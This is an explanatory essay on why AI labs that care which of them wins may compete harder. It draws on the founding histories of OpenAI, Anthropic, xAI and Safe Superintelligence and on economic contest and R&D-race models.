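# Caring who wins the AI race as a motive for competing harder

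## What does it mean for an AI lab to care who wins?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and people in the field call both the models and the companies "the frontier". Some of these companies say they build AI partly because they think it could do enormous harm. They argue that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any one company decides, and that some builders are more careful than others, so it is better for the careful ones to be in the lead.

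*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes the company's development of AI as "a calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede the ground to developers less focused on safety. Similar reasoning played a part in the founding of OpenAI.

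A safety-motivated lab is an AI developer that gives reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason for its existence. If the lab believes its stated reason, it loses something when a less careful rival leads or finishes first, whatever happens to its own profits. A lab cares who wins if it counts that as a loss in itself.

The argument works only if the danger depends on who builds the AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. According to Amodei, whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

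It is uncertain how much the danger depends on who builds the AI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sketches three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are nearly sufficient, so catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much smarter than its makers, and Anthropic's job is to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions can stop anyone from building one. The intermediate scenario is the only one in which a careful company helps by building, because catastrophe is plausible there and a large scientific effort can avert it. Anthropic warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

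*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), argues that racing changes an opponent's incentives, and that opponents are substantially less likely to race against someone who refrains. If so, racers are partly causing the competition they assume would happen anyway. This argument is probably stronger for two great powers than for one company among several, because one company's restraint would change the others' plans less.

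### What counts as winning

Winning can mean reaching some decisive capability before anyone else. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that capability is superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and the likely racers are the United States and China. Winning can also mean having the best models for a time, and the customers and influence they bring. A mathematical model in *To regulate or not* (2019) includes both kinds of winning. The fastest developer gets a small benefit in each round of development, and whoever completes the final round gets a far larger prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds that being first may mean being first to develop, deploy or control a technology, and the same firm need not be first in all three.

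Losing is worse in a race with a finish line, because the loss is permanent. When a careful lab loses only a temporary lead, it can catch up, and the harm its rival does in the meantime has some limit.

Anthropic's leadership speaks of winning both as holding a strong position and as finishing first. Its "race to the top" is a plan to use a strong market position to draw rivals into safer practices, and Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind. The plan works better if Anthropic is ahead, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. In the essay describing this plan, he also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which implies a finish line of some sort. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports a blunter account from Jacob Coxon, a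 researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that staff there understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Coxon had worked at the company for only four months, so the account rests on direct but brief experience.

A temporary lead in AI may be becoming more likely to turn into a decisive one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If models do the research, a lead of a few months could grow into a longer one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" and gets AI to improve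 AI. He takes this to be the core of its business plan.

To hold their position, labs mainly buy computing power. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The 2026 figure was more than half of its revenue for the period. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Labs also spend heavily on researchers, and Anthropic's filing lists hiring and keeping staff among the possible uses of the new money.

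A lab can also sacrifice caution by releasing a model earlier and testing it less, and its financial accounts won't show this. *To regulate or not* models a race in which a developer may be able to go faster only by ignoring some safety procedures. In Axios's *Scoop* (2026), Coxon had seen no case in which Anthropic compromised safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

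### Three motives and two labs

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, are in a race that one of them will win. Let W be the value to Alder of winning, and L the value to Alder of Birch winning. Alder's stake is W − L, or how much more it values its own win than Birch's. Economists think about invention similarly. Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* describes the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research, minus what it would earn if it did not. The stake instead compares winning with losing, and it can include things other than profit.

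Suppose the winner earns a profit of 10 units and the loser earns nothing. If Alder wants only profit, then W is 10, L is 0 and the stake is 10.

Suppose Alder also values consumers, so it counts the benefit users get from the technology as a gain, whichever firm supplies it. If that benefit is worth 6, W rises to 16 and L rises to 6, so the stake is still 10. This motive matters to people who build AI. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of a disease a few years before medicine could cure it. But a cure is worth the same to a patient whichever firm's model finds it. Valuing consumers gives Alder a reason to want some firm to finish soon (a fuller comparison has to count this), but no reason to insist on being that firm. If Alder thinks its own product would serve users slightly better, only the difference in benefit adds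 to the stake.

The stake changes if Alder cares who wins. Suppose Alder counts a disaster as a loss of 100 and believes the chance of one is 10% if it wins and 20% if Birch does. The expected loss is then 10 if Alder wins and 20 if Birch does, so W falls to 0, L falls to −20, and the stake doubles to 20. Winning is worth less to Alder than to the pure profit-seeker, but Alder has more reason to compete because the value of losing has fallen further.

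| What Alder counts | W | L | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Profit and the users' gain | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Profit, and a 20% chance of disaster whoever wins | −10 | −20 | 10 |
| Profit, and a chance of disaster of 10% under Alder, 20% under Birch | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| No profit, and a chance of disaster of 10% under Alder, 20% under Birch | −10 | −20 | 10 |

If Alder thinks disaster is equally likely whichever lab wins, fear of disaster lowers W and L by the same amount and adds nothing to the stake. High estimates of the risk therefore don't explain why a lab would want to be first. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Estimates like these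 are reasons to build slowly or not at all. They give a lab a reason to lead only if it also believes the risk would be higher with a rival in front.

Two of the values of W in the table are negative. In those cases Alder would prefer that neither lab won, an outcome worth 0, and it races only because it believes somebody will build powerful AI anyway. Without that premise, even a lab with a large stake may have no reason to build anything.

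### Neither greed nor spite

In the last row of the table, Alder gets no profit but still has a stake of 10. Its motive is a belief about what Birch would do with success. There are two such beliefs, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that helps distinguish them.

In their model a team values its own successful AI project at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". If e is 0, the team is indifferent to who builds AI; if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Let Alder's project avoid disaster with probability *a* and Birch's with probability *b*. Then W is *a*, L is *b*(1 − e), and a little rearrangement gives

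stake = (*a* − *b*) + e*b*.

The term *a* − *b* is the difference in carefulness, and *eb* is how much Alder dislikes Birch succeeding safely. When both teams are equally safe, the first term is zero, leaving safety times enmity, the gain from winning that Armstrong and colleagues use.

A lab may therefore have no enmity, and be delighted to see Birch build AI safely, but still care who wins because it doubts that Birch will. The wish to keep authoritarian states from building AI first has a different basis, which is that such a state might build a perfectly controllable system and use it to watch and repress its people. In the model, this counts as enmity, but the word is misleading because one can object to a surveillance state without hating anybody.

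In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) studied sales in which a buyer who goes without the object suffers a harm that depends on who gets it. Auction economists call this an "identity-dependent externality". A country with little use for a warhead, for example, may still pay a good deal to keep it from a particular neighbour. The three economists found that the seller can extract money even from buyers who don't get the object. If the externalities are large enough, the seller does best to sell to nobody and still collect some payments.

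Competitiveness is different from caring who wins. In *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), an experiment in which people invested money to compete for a cash prize, players in a three-person contest invested more than the prize alone would justify. Their investment was consistent with an added "joy of winning", a value placed on the win itself, worth about half the prize. Joy of winning raises W regardless of who the other players are, whereas caring who wins lowers L and would disappear if the rival were equally careful and trustworthy.

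Real companies have mixed motives. Nolan quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was speaking in a personal capacity, as naming two reasons why AI companies keep building something they believe could cause human extinction: commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Askell and colleagues call commercial success central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. The law also allows for mixed motives. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

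This makes the motive hard to detect from outside. A firm that wants only money may also dread a rival's victory. *Publish or Perish* points out that losing a patent race can cut a firm's revenue substantially or drive it out of the market. Such a firm has a low L for commercial reasons. Hard competition is therefore weak evidence that a lab cares who wins in the sense meant here, and a lab's own statements show only what it claims to believe.

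Caring who wins gives a lab a larger stake in the race, which suggests that it will compete harder. But how hard it competes also depends on how much extra spending improves its chances and on how its rivals respond.

The other question is whether acting on the motive makes the outcome safer, and the example gives some cause for worry. Suppose Alder also wants profit and puts Birch's risk of disaster at 20%. Alder will then prefer its own victory as long as its own risk is below 30%, because W is greater than L until that point. A lab that entered the race to be the careful one could therefore, once it also wants profit, prefer winning with a 25% risk of disaster to losing to a rival with a 20% risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises a similar fear about governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were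 to lag behind a rival. The 20% is also only Alder's estimate of Birch's risk, and Birch may have a similar opinion of Alder.

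## How did the argument shape the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals?

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from court documents. Altman had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-style pay. Musk thought this "probably worth a conversation", and they announced OpenAI that December.

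In making his case, Altman considered whether humanity could refrain from building AI, but not whether he should. Someone who thinks AI is inevitable can still stay out of the race and fund safety research or a campaign for regulation. Altman did favour regulation, but in June he suggested delaying a letter on the subject until the lab was under way. He also gave no reason in the May email for fearing Google.

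### The fear of DeepMind

One reason for founding OpenAI was Musk's fear that DeepMind, a London AI lab Google had bought in 2014, would win the AI race. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) describes a November 2015 email that became an exhibit in the trial of Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In it, he proposed calling the new lab "Freemind", to suggest the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In a February 2016 message that appears in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

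Musk feared concentrated power, so even a DeepMind whose AI worked perfectly would have worried him. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this is closer to enmity than to a difference in carefulness. Altman's plan reflected the same concern. He wanted to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. He also wanted a safety board to act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous.

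Musk had some evidence that DeepMind might win. In a message that OpenAI (2024) later published, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, given its resources. He offered only his impression of DeepMind's philosophy as evidence of what it would do after winning. At the trial in 2026, he testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By then Musk was suing OpenAI and running a competitor, but his testimony agrees with what he wrote in 2015.

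This fear made OpenAI spend more almost immediately. On the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and asked to raise everybody's pay. The next day the founding team's salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000. In February, when Greg Brockman, a co-founder making job offers, asked how high to go, Musk told him to go higher or they would "get whipped by Deepmind". If Altman had heard correctly, DeepMind was also preparing to spend more because of OpenAI.

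The founders heard objections. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published emails, warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, and Musk agreed. Although they were willing to change how they built AI, neither asked whether to build it at all. Musk came close to that question in April, when he asked Nvidia's chief executive for an early supercomputer and wrote that OpenAI's goal was to develop safe AGI and hopefully avoid "paving the road to hell with good intentions".

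### The founders fear each other

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders believed that keeping up with Google would take billions of dollars. In July Sutskever listed what "the business of building safe AGI" required: the best results in the field every year, an expansion from 600 AI training chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be enough to build AGI, and that with the money OpenAI would have a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

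Donors were unlikely to give that much, so the founders began negotiating over a for-profit company and soon disagreed about who would control it. Field describes an August note in which Musk's aide Shivon Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to go and start a company. A draft ownership table from September gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and the other three founders about 11% each.

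On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman. They reminded Musk of his concern that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they shared it. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that absolute control was extremely important to him. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

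Altman and Musk had argued for founding OpenAI because they didn't trust Google with AGI. Now two of their colleagues, Brockman and Sutskever, didn't trust Musk with it, for much the same reasons. Their evidence was better than Musk's had been, because they had watched him bargain for control, whereas he had been guessing at DeepMind's intentions from outside.

In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." This undercuts the case for racing, because a disaster that is equally likely whoever wins is no reason to care who wins. He added that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". But in the same email he proposed that OpenAI grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, with custom chips and a massive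 data centre.

Musk left the following month. Brockman testified that Musk planned to start an AGI competitor inside Tesla and cared most about having "a counterweight to Google/Deepmind" (Lopatto, 2026). Lawler (2026) describes an exhibit in which Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with Google/DeepMind. That December, Musk told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI created a for-profit arm with capped returns in March 2019.

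Both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to choose these documents carefully. OpenAI published its selection to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. Even so, private messages from the time are better evidence of motive than testimony nine years later. The jury did not settle the question of motive. It rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

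### Anthropic leaves OpenAI

Seven former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the founder who has written most about whether to build AI at all. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016 and facing "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He believed the danger depended on how people built AI, so he concluded that the overall risk could be lower with a careful company than without one. It could develop safety methods that others would copy, attract talent by behaving responsibly and press for good rules.

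Amodei's claim is harder to support than Altman's. Altman needed only to believe that somebody else would be a better winner than Google, while Amodei also has to account for Anthropic's effect on everyone else, including any acceleration of the race. He admits this drawback but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy.

Amodei doesn't name a company he was afraid would win when he describes Anthropic's founding. OpenAI, which all seven founders had just left, is the obvious candidate, but that is an inference. The "calculated bet" passage in *Claude's Constitution* doesn't name a rival either. The founders' public statements therefore provide less evidence about a particular rival than Musk's emails do, perhaps because people write more freely in private.

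Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, adds a reason for frontier work that does not depend on who else is doing it. Some dangers may appear only in very capable models, and some safety methods may work only on large ones, so researchers need such models to study. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. A lab that cares who wins wants a lead, but this argument requires only access to frontier models, which a lab in second or third place could have.

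Anthropic had already tried holding back a chatbot. By the summer of 2022, the company had about 50 people and a working version of Claude (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic*). Some staff worried that if Claude succeeded, other labs would rush out their own chatbots with less testing, and Amodei shared enough of that fear to keep Claude private. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the rush began anyway. Anthropic formally introduced Claude the following March. Amodei later told *Time* that waiting was probably the right thing to do.

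This episode supports the claim that one lab's restraint cannot stop a race, because OpenAI acted without prompting from Anthropic. It also shows that Anthropic's leaders saw that their own success could start one. They had already built the model, so they were only deciding when to release it.

Anthropic still uses its founding argument. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing (2026) quotes the description in Anthropic's constitution of the company's "peculiar position" as the developer of a technology it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history, and finds versions of the statement all over the company's website. Anthropic gives investors a softer version, displaying on its share-sale page a passage from the founders' letter about faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness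 to make real sacrifices for safety.

### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

According to OpenAI, Musk started xAI in March 2023. The same month, he signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. By 15 May he was telling staff at Twitter, which he also owned, that purchases of AI chips "are necessary" and that xAI should pay for them, according to another email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails. At xAI's public launch in July, he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. Altman had reasoned the same way in 2015, but OpenAI was now among the companies to beat.

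Musk's complaint had also changed. He accused OpenAI of becoming a closed, profit-seeking company and of training its models to be politically correct, and he argued that an AI built to seek the truth and understand the universe would be safer for humanity. The first charge was based on public facts about OpenAI's structure, but the safety claim was conjecture. xAI merged with SpaceX in 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so the lab now belongs to a much larger company under Musk, whose control Brockman and Sutskever had feared.

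Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he and other board members briefly removed Altman. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their launch statement promised that a safe superintelligence would be their only product and that their business model would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure, which implies a criticism of labs that sell products along the way. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The statement did not name anyone they feared would win the race, or discuss the option of not building superintelligence.

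### From Google to China

China was part of the argument before Anthropic existed. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and, at some later date, a government project.

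Musk worried that China could steal whatever OpenAI developed. If it can, a lab at the frontier is producing what it wants to keep from China. The worry is a stronger reason for better security, and perhaps government protection, than for building faster. By 2024 OpenAI was making the simpler argument that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI".

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he describes the arrival of powerful AI as "turbulent and inevitable". He argues that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop without a means of enforcing the agreement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his description of China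 as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, with an autocratic government that already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Anthropic makes a milder form of the argument in its prospectus, where, Nolan reports, it warns of authoritarian governments using AI to build surveillance states and commits itself to working with free societies to counter them.

The fear of China winning is better supported by evidence of its conduct than Musk's fear of DeepMind was, because China's surveillance of its people is well documented. The prediction that China would keep racing regardless is less certain. It rests on AI's military and economic value, and on Amodei's statement that he can't see how anyone could enforce a halt. Amodei's position has also changed. In January he called even a substantial slowdown untenable. By November he still thought a pause "infeasible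 and undesirable", but wanted the field to slow down enough to proceed safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The national argument also gives a lab no reason to beat rivals from its own country. If Alder and Birch are both American, China loses whichever of them wins, so fear of China doesn't raise Alder's stake in beating Birch. That fear would even be a reason for the two to share their safety research and computing power. To justify competing with OpenAI as well as with China, Anthropic must also believe that OpenAI would be a worse winner than itself.

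A lab can't simply trust its own government either. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February 2026 by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic considers a democratic government's victory safer than an authoritarian one's, but evidently only under some conditions.

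### Each distrustful founder adds a competitor

Distrust of Google led to the founding of OpenAI. Musk later left OpenAI for Tesla and eventually founded xAI, partly because OpenAI's founders distrusted one another. Others who left after him founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Founding new labs did not take the distrusted ones, Google and OpenAI, out of the race.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the founders feared. If the danger is that one group will control AGI alone, the remedy is more competitors. Brockman argued in 2016 that many agents with similar capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". But each new lab adds to the danger of a careless mistake, because it could make the mistake itself and it gives the others more reason to hurry. OpenAI's founders mostly feared control by one group. In his account of Anthropic's founding, Amodei gives more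 weight to the fear of a careless mistake, but he also responded by starting another lab, and he relied on its example to offset the harm.

The argument is also easy to reuse. A founder needs to believe only that AI is coming and that they are more trustworthy than the people currently ahead, and many capable people will believe the second. Even if one founder's entry changes little, the combined effect of a hundred people reasoning this way could be large.

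Anthropic's early funders faced the same problem. A critical account of its first years, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, quotes Tallinn defending his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so without him Anthropic would probably have raised it from ordinary venture capitalists. But he accepts a criticism based on functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. He mentions that Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest.

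### Money, ambition and control

There are less flattering explanations for these foundings, including money. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had allowed the idea of financial return in two or three years "to drive our decisions". They had kept quiet about Musk's control because their own shares seemed good enough. This is strong evidence that money mattered, since they were confessing to colleagues and had nothing obvious to gain. But it concerns the plan for a company, not the founding two years earlier, when OpenAI warned recruits in a draft announcement that the pay was low compared with what others would offer.

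The financial success of Anthropic's founders is weak evidence of why they left OpenAI, because they could hardly have counted on it in 2021. The company priced its shares at $83 in November 2026, and Singh puts its value at $1.5 trillion.

Musk's conduct is harder to explain by fear of Google alone. If he had wanted only a strong rival to DeepMind, he might have kept funding OpenAI on terms the other founders could accept. But he stopped when they challenged his control. By OpenAI's account, he argued four months later that it would fail unless it merged into Tesla, so he may have come to think he needed the merger both to control OpenAI and to beat Google. OpenAI also says he told its founders he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but OpenAI is his opponent and the call was private.

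Critics offer a similar explanation for Anthropic. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, scientists, lawyers and technology executives accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while it races to build self-improving AI first. They call this an attempt "to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the organisation's support for the statement just before the share sale. The signatories include Nate Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Their reasons for criticising Anthropic probably differ. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI and now runs a different AI company.

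The statement describes what Anthropic does, and a sincere founder and a cynical one could both do it. Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private in 2022 is better evidence of motive, because it gave OpenAI a large commercial opening, which is difficult to explain if Anthropic's concern for safety was only branding. But the founders have also kept a great deal of power. According to Anthropic, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the total shareholder vote after the share sale, although an independent trust will choose a majority of the board. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

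This avoids the one-person rule that Brockman and Sutskever objected to in 2017, but it leaves a small group in charge of technology that the group considers dangerous. Amodei acknowledges the problem in the passage that Axios quotes, where he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments and calls this "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one.

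## Why does caring who wins raise effort more than valuing consumers does?

A lab has reason to spend more on a race when the extra spending gets it something it would not get anyway. If users will benefit whichever lab wins, Alder can at most bring that benefit forward by spending more. If Alder dreads a win by Birch, spending more also makes that win less likely. Two simple models show how much this matters. In the first, the labs' spending affects only who wins, while in the second it also determines how soon one of them wins.

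### When somebody is sure to win

Suppose Alder and Birch each decide how much to spend, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If Alder spends 30 and Birch spends 10, Alder wins three times out of four. Neither lab gets its money back. Economists often use this model, Gordon Tullock's, for contests in which luck plays a large part. *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior* (Linster 1993) extended it to players who care which of the others wins if they lose.

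Let x be Alder's spending and y Birch's. Alder can then expect

L + (W − L) · x/(x + y) − x.

Alder gets L whatever happens, so its spending only buys a better chance at the stake, W − L. One more unit of spending raises that chance by y/(x + y)². Alder should stop when this increase, multiplied by the stake, is worth no more than the unit it costs. If the two labs are alike they spend the same amount, and the rule becomes

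x = (W − L)/4.

Suppose the winner earns 100 and the loser earns nothing, in which case each lab spends 25. If both labs also value consumers, and users get a benefit of 80 whoever wins, the value of winning (W) rises to 180 and the value of losing (L) rises to 80. The stake is still 100, so each lab still spends 25. Spending would stay the same even if the benefit were 8,000, because the benefit adds equally to W and L.

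Suppose instead that each lab counts the other's victory as a loss of 60. W stays at 100, L falls to −60 and the stake rises to 160, so each lab spends 40, which is 60% more effort. The odds are still even because the two labs' extra spending cancels out. Each lab's expected result falls from 25 to −20. Of that drop of 45, 30 comes from the even chance of suffering the loss and 15 from the extra spending.

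If only Alder has the motive, it spends about 37.9 and Birch about 23.7, because in this contest the labs spend in proportion to their stakes. Alder's chance of winning rises to 62%. Birch spends slightly less than before, since an extra unit of spending raises its chance of winning by less when Alder spends more.

These results don't depend on luck playing a large part. In *Extremism Drives Out Moderation*, Klose and Kovenock (2012) study a contest in which the biggest spender always wins and everyone pays what they spend. They call the stake a player's "reach", the most it would pay for a certain win instead of a certain win by a particular opponent. Two equally matched players each pick an amount at random between zero and the stake, so that the other can't predict it, and spend half the stake on average. With the numbers above, that is 50 each for profit alone and 80 each when both dread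 the other's win. Both amounts are higher than in Tullock's contest, but the motive again raises spending by 60%.

There is some experimental evidence that people respond to L in this way. *Consolidation of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Linster, Slate and Waller, 2002) reports two sessions in which students, in groups of three, spent play money to win shares of a prize and were paid in real cash. Two of the three were partners, and each partner received part of the value of the other's share. Increasing that part made a partner's success a better substitute for one's own, and total spending fell by 25%, from 57 units to 43, compared with a predicted fall of 20%. The partner who valued the prize less was predicted to leave more of the spending to the other, cutting its share of the pair's total from 41% to 10%, but its actual share fell only from 50% to 34%. The experiment made a particular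 rival's win more welcome, whereas a safety-motivated lab finds it less welcome. The students were also paid in cash for their partner's success, so the results are little evidence of how people act on a fear that no one pays them to have.

### When the date matters too

The contest above understates the consumer motive because it leaves out the benefit of finishing sooner. A cure found this year helps people who would otherwise die before next year, so a lab that values consumers has a reason to hurry even if it doesn't care who finishes first.

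Economists model this as a race against time. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski 2008), each firm has a success rate, its chance per year of making the discovery, which it can raise by spending more. A firm working alone with a success rate of 10% a year would take ten years on average. Alder's success rate is h_i and Birch's is h_j. Alder spends c(h_i) per year to maintain its rate. The discount rate, r, measures impatience. At 5%, a gain next year is worth about 5% less than the same gain today.

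Let V be the value to Alder of being in the race. At any moment Alder may win, at rate h_i, and exchange V for W. Birch may also win, at rate h_j, and leave Alder with L. Meanwhile Alder pays its running cost. The expected gains and losses per year must add up to an ordinary return on something worth V:

rV = h_i(W − V) + h_j(L − V) − c(h_i).

Alder raises its success rate until the cost of a little more speed, written c′(h_i), equals W − V, which is what it gains at the moment it wins. Solving the equation for V and substituting the answer into c′(h_i) = W − V gives

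(r + h_i + h_j) c′(h_i) = rW + h_j(W − L) + c(h_i).

The right-hand side lists Alder's reasons to go faster. Alder would get W sooner, which is worth rW. It would be less likely to lose the prize to Birch, which is worth h_j(W − L). And it would stop paying the running cost once it had won.

A consumer benefit B that arrives whoever wins raises W and L equally, so it cancels out of the stake and adds only rB to the right-hand side. This is the interest on the benefit, or the value lost when users wait another year, so the consumer motive grows with Alder's impatience. A loss D from Birch's victory lowers only L and adds h_jD, the yearly chance that Birch wins multiplied by the harm Alder expects from it. The fear of losing therefore grows as Birch gets closer to success.

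If B and D are the same size, fear of losing is the stronger motive whenever Birch's success rate is above the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, the consumer motive is stronger only if Birch is more than 20 years from success on its own. At 1%, Birch would have to be more than 100 years away.

Suppose the running cost is 500h² a year, where h is the success rate, so a 10% rate costs 5 a year and a 20% rate costs 20. The labs are alike, the winner's profit is 100, and the loser gets nothing. B and D are both 60.

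| What both labs count | Success rate, r = 5% | Rise | Success rate, r = 1% | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 7.7% | | 7.0% | |
| Profit and a users' gain of 60, whoever wins | 9.2% | 19% | 7.4% | 7% |
| Profit and a loss of 60 if the other wins | 10.5% | 37% | 10.6% | 53% |

At the higher discount rate, the expected wait for a winner falls from 6.5 years to 5.5 when the labs value consumers, and to 4.8 when they fear each other. Relative to profit, a lower discount rate weakens the consumer motive but strengthens the fear motive. This matters for safety-motivated labs, because people who worry about humanity's long-term future tend to discount it very little.

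A patient lab should also put a higher value on a cure, since the benefits go on for ever. A stream of benefits worth b a year has a total value of B = b/r, so rB is b, and a year's delay loses a year's benefits however patient the lab is. But if the harm from a bad winner is just as lasting, D grows in the same way, and the comparison is still between r and h_j.

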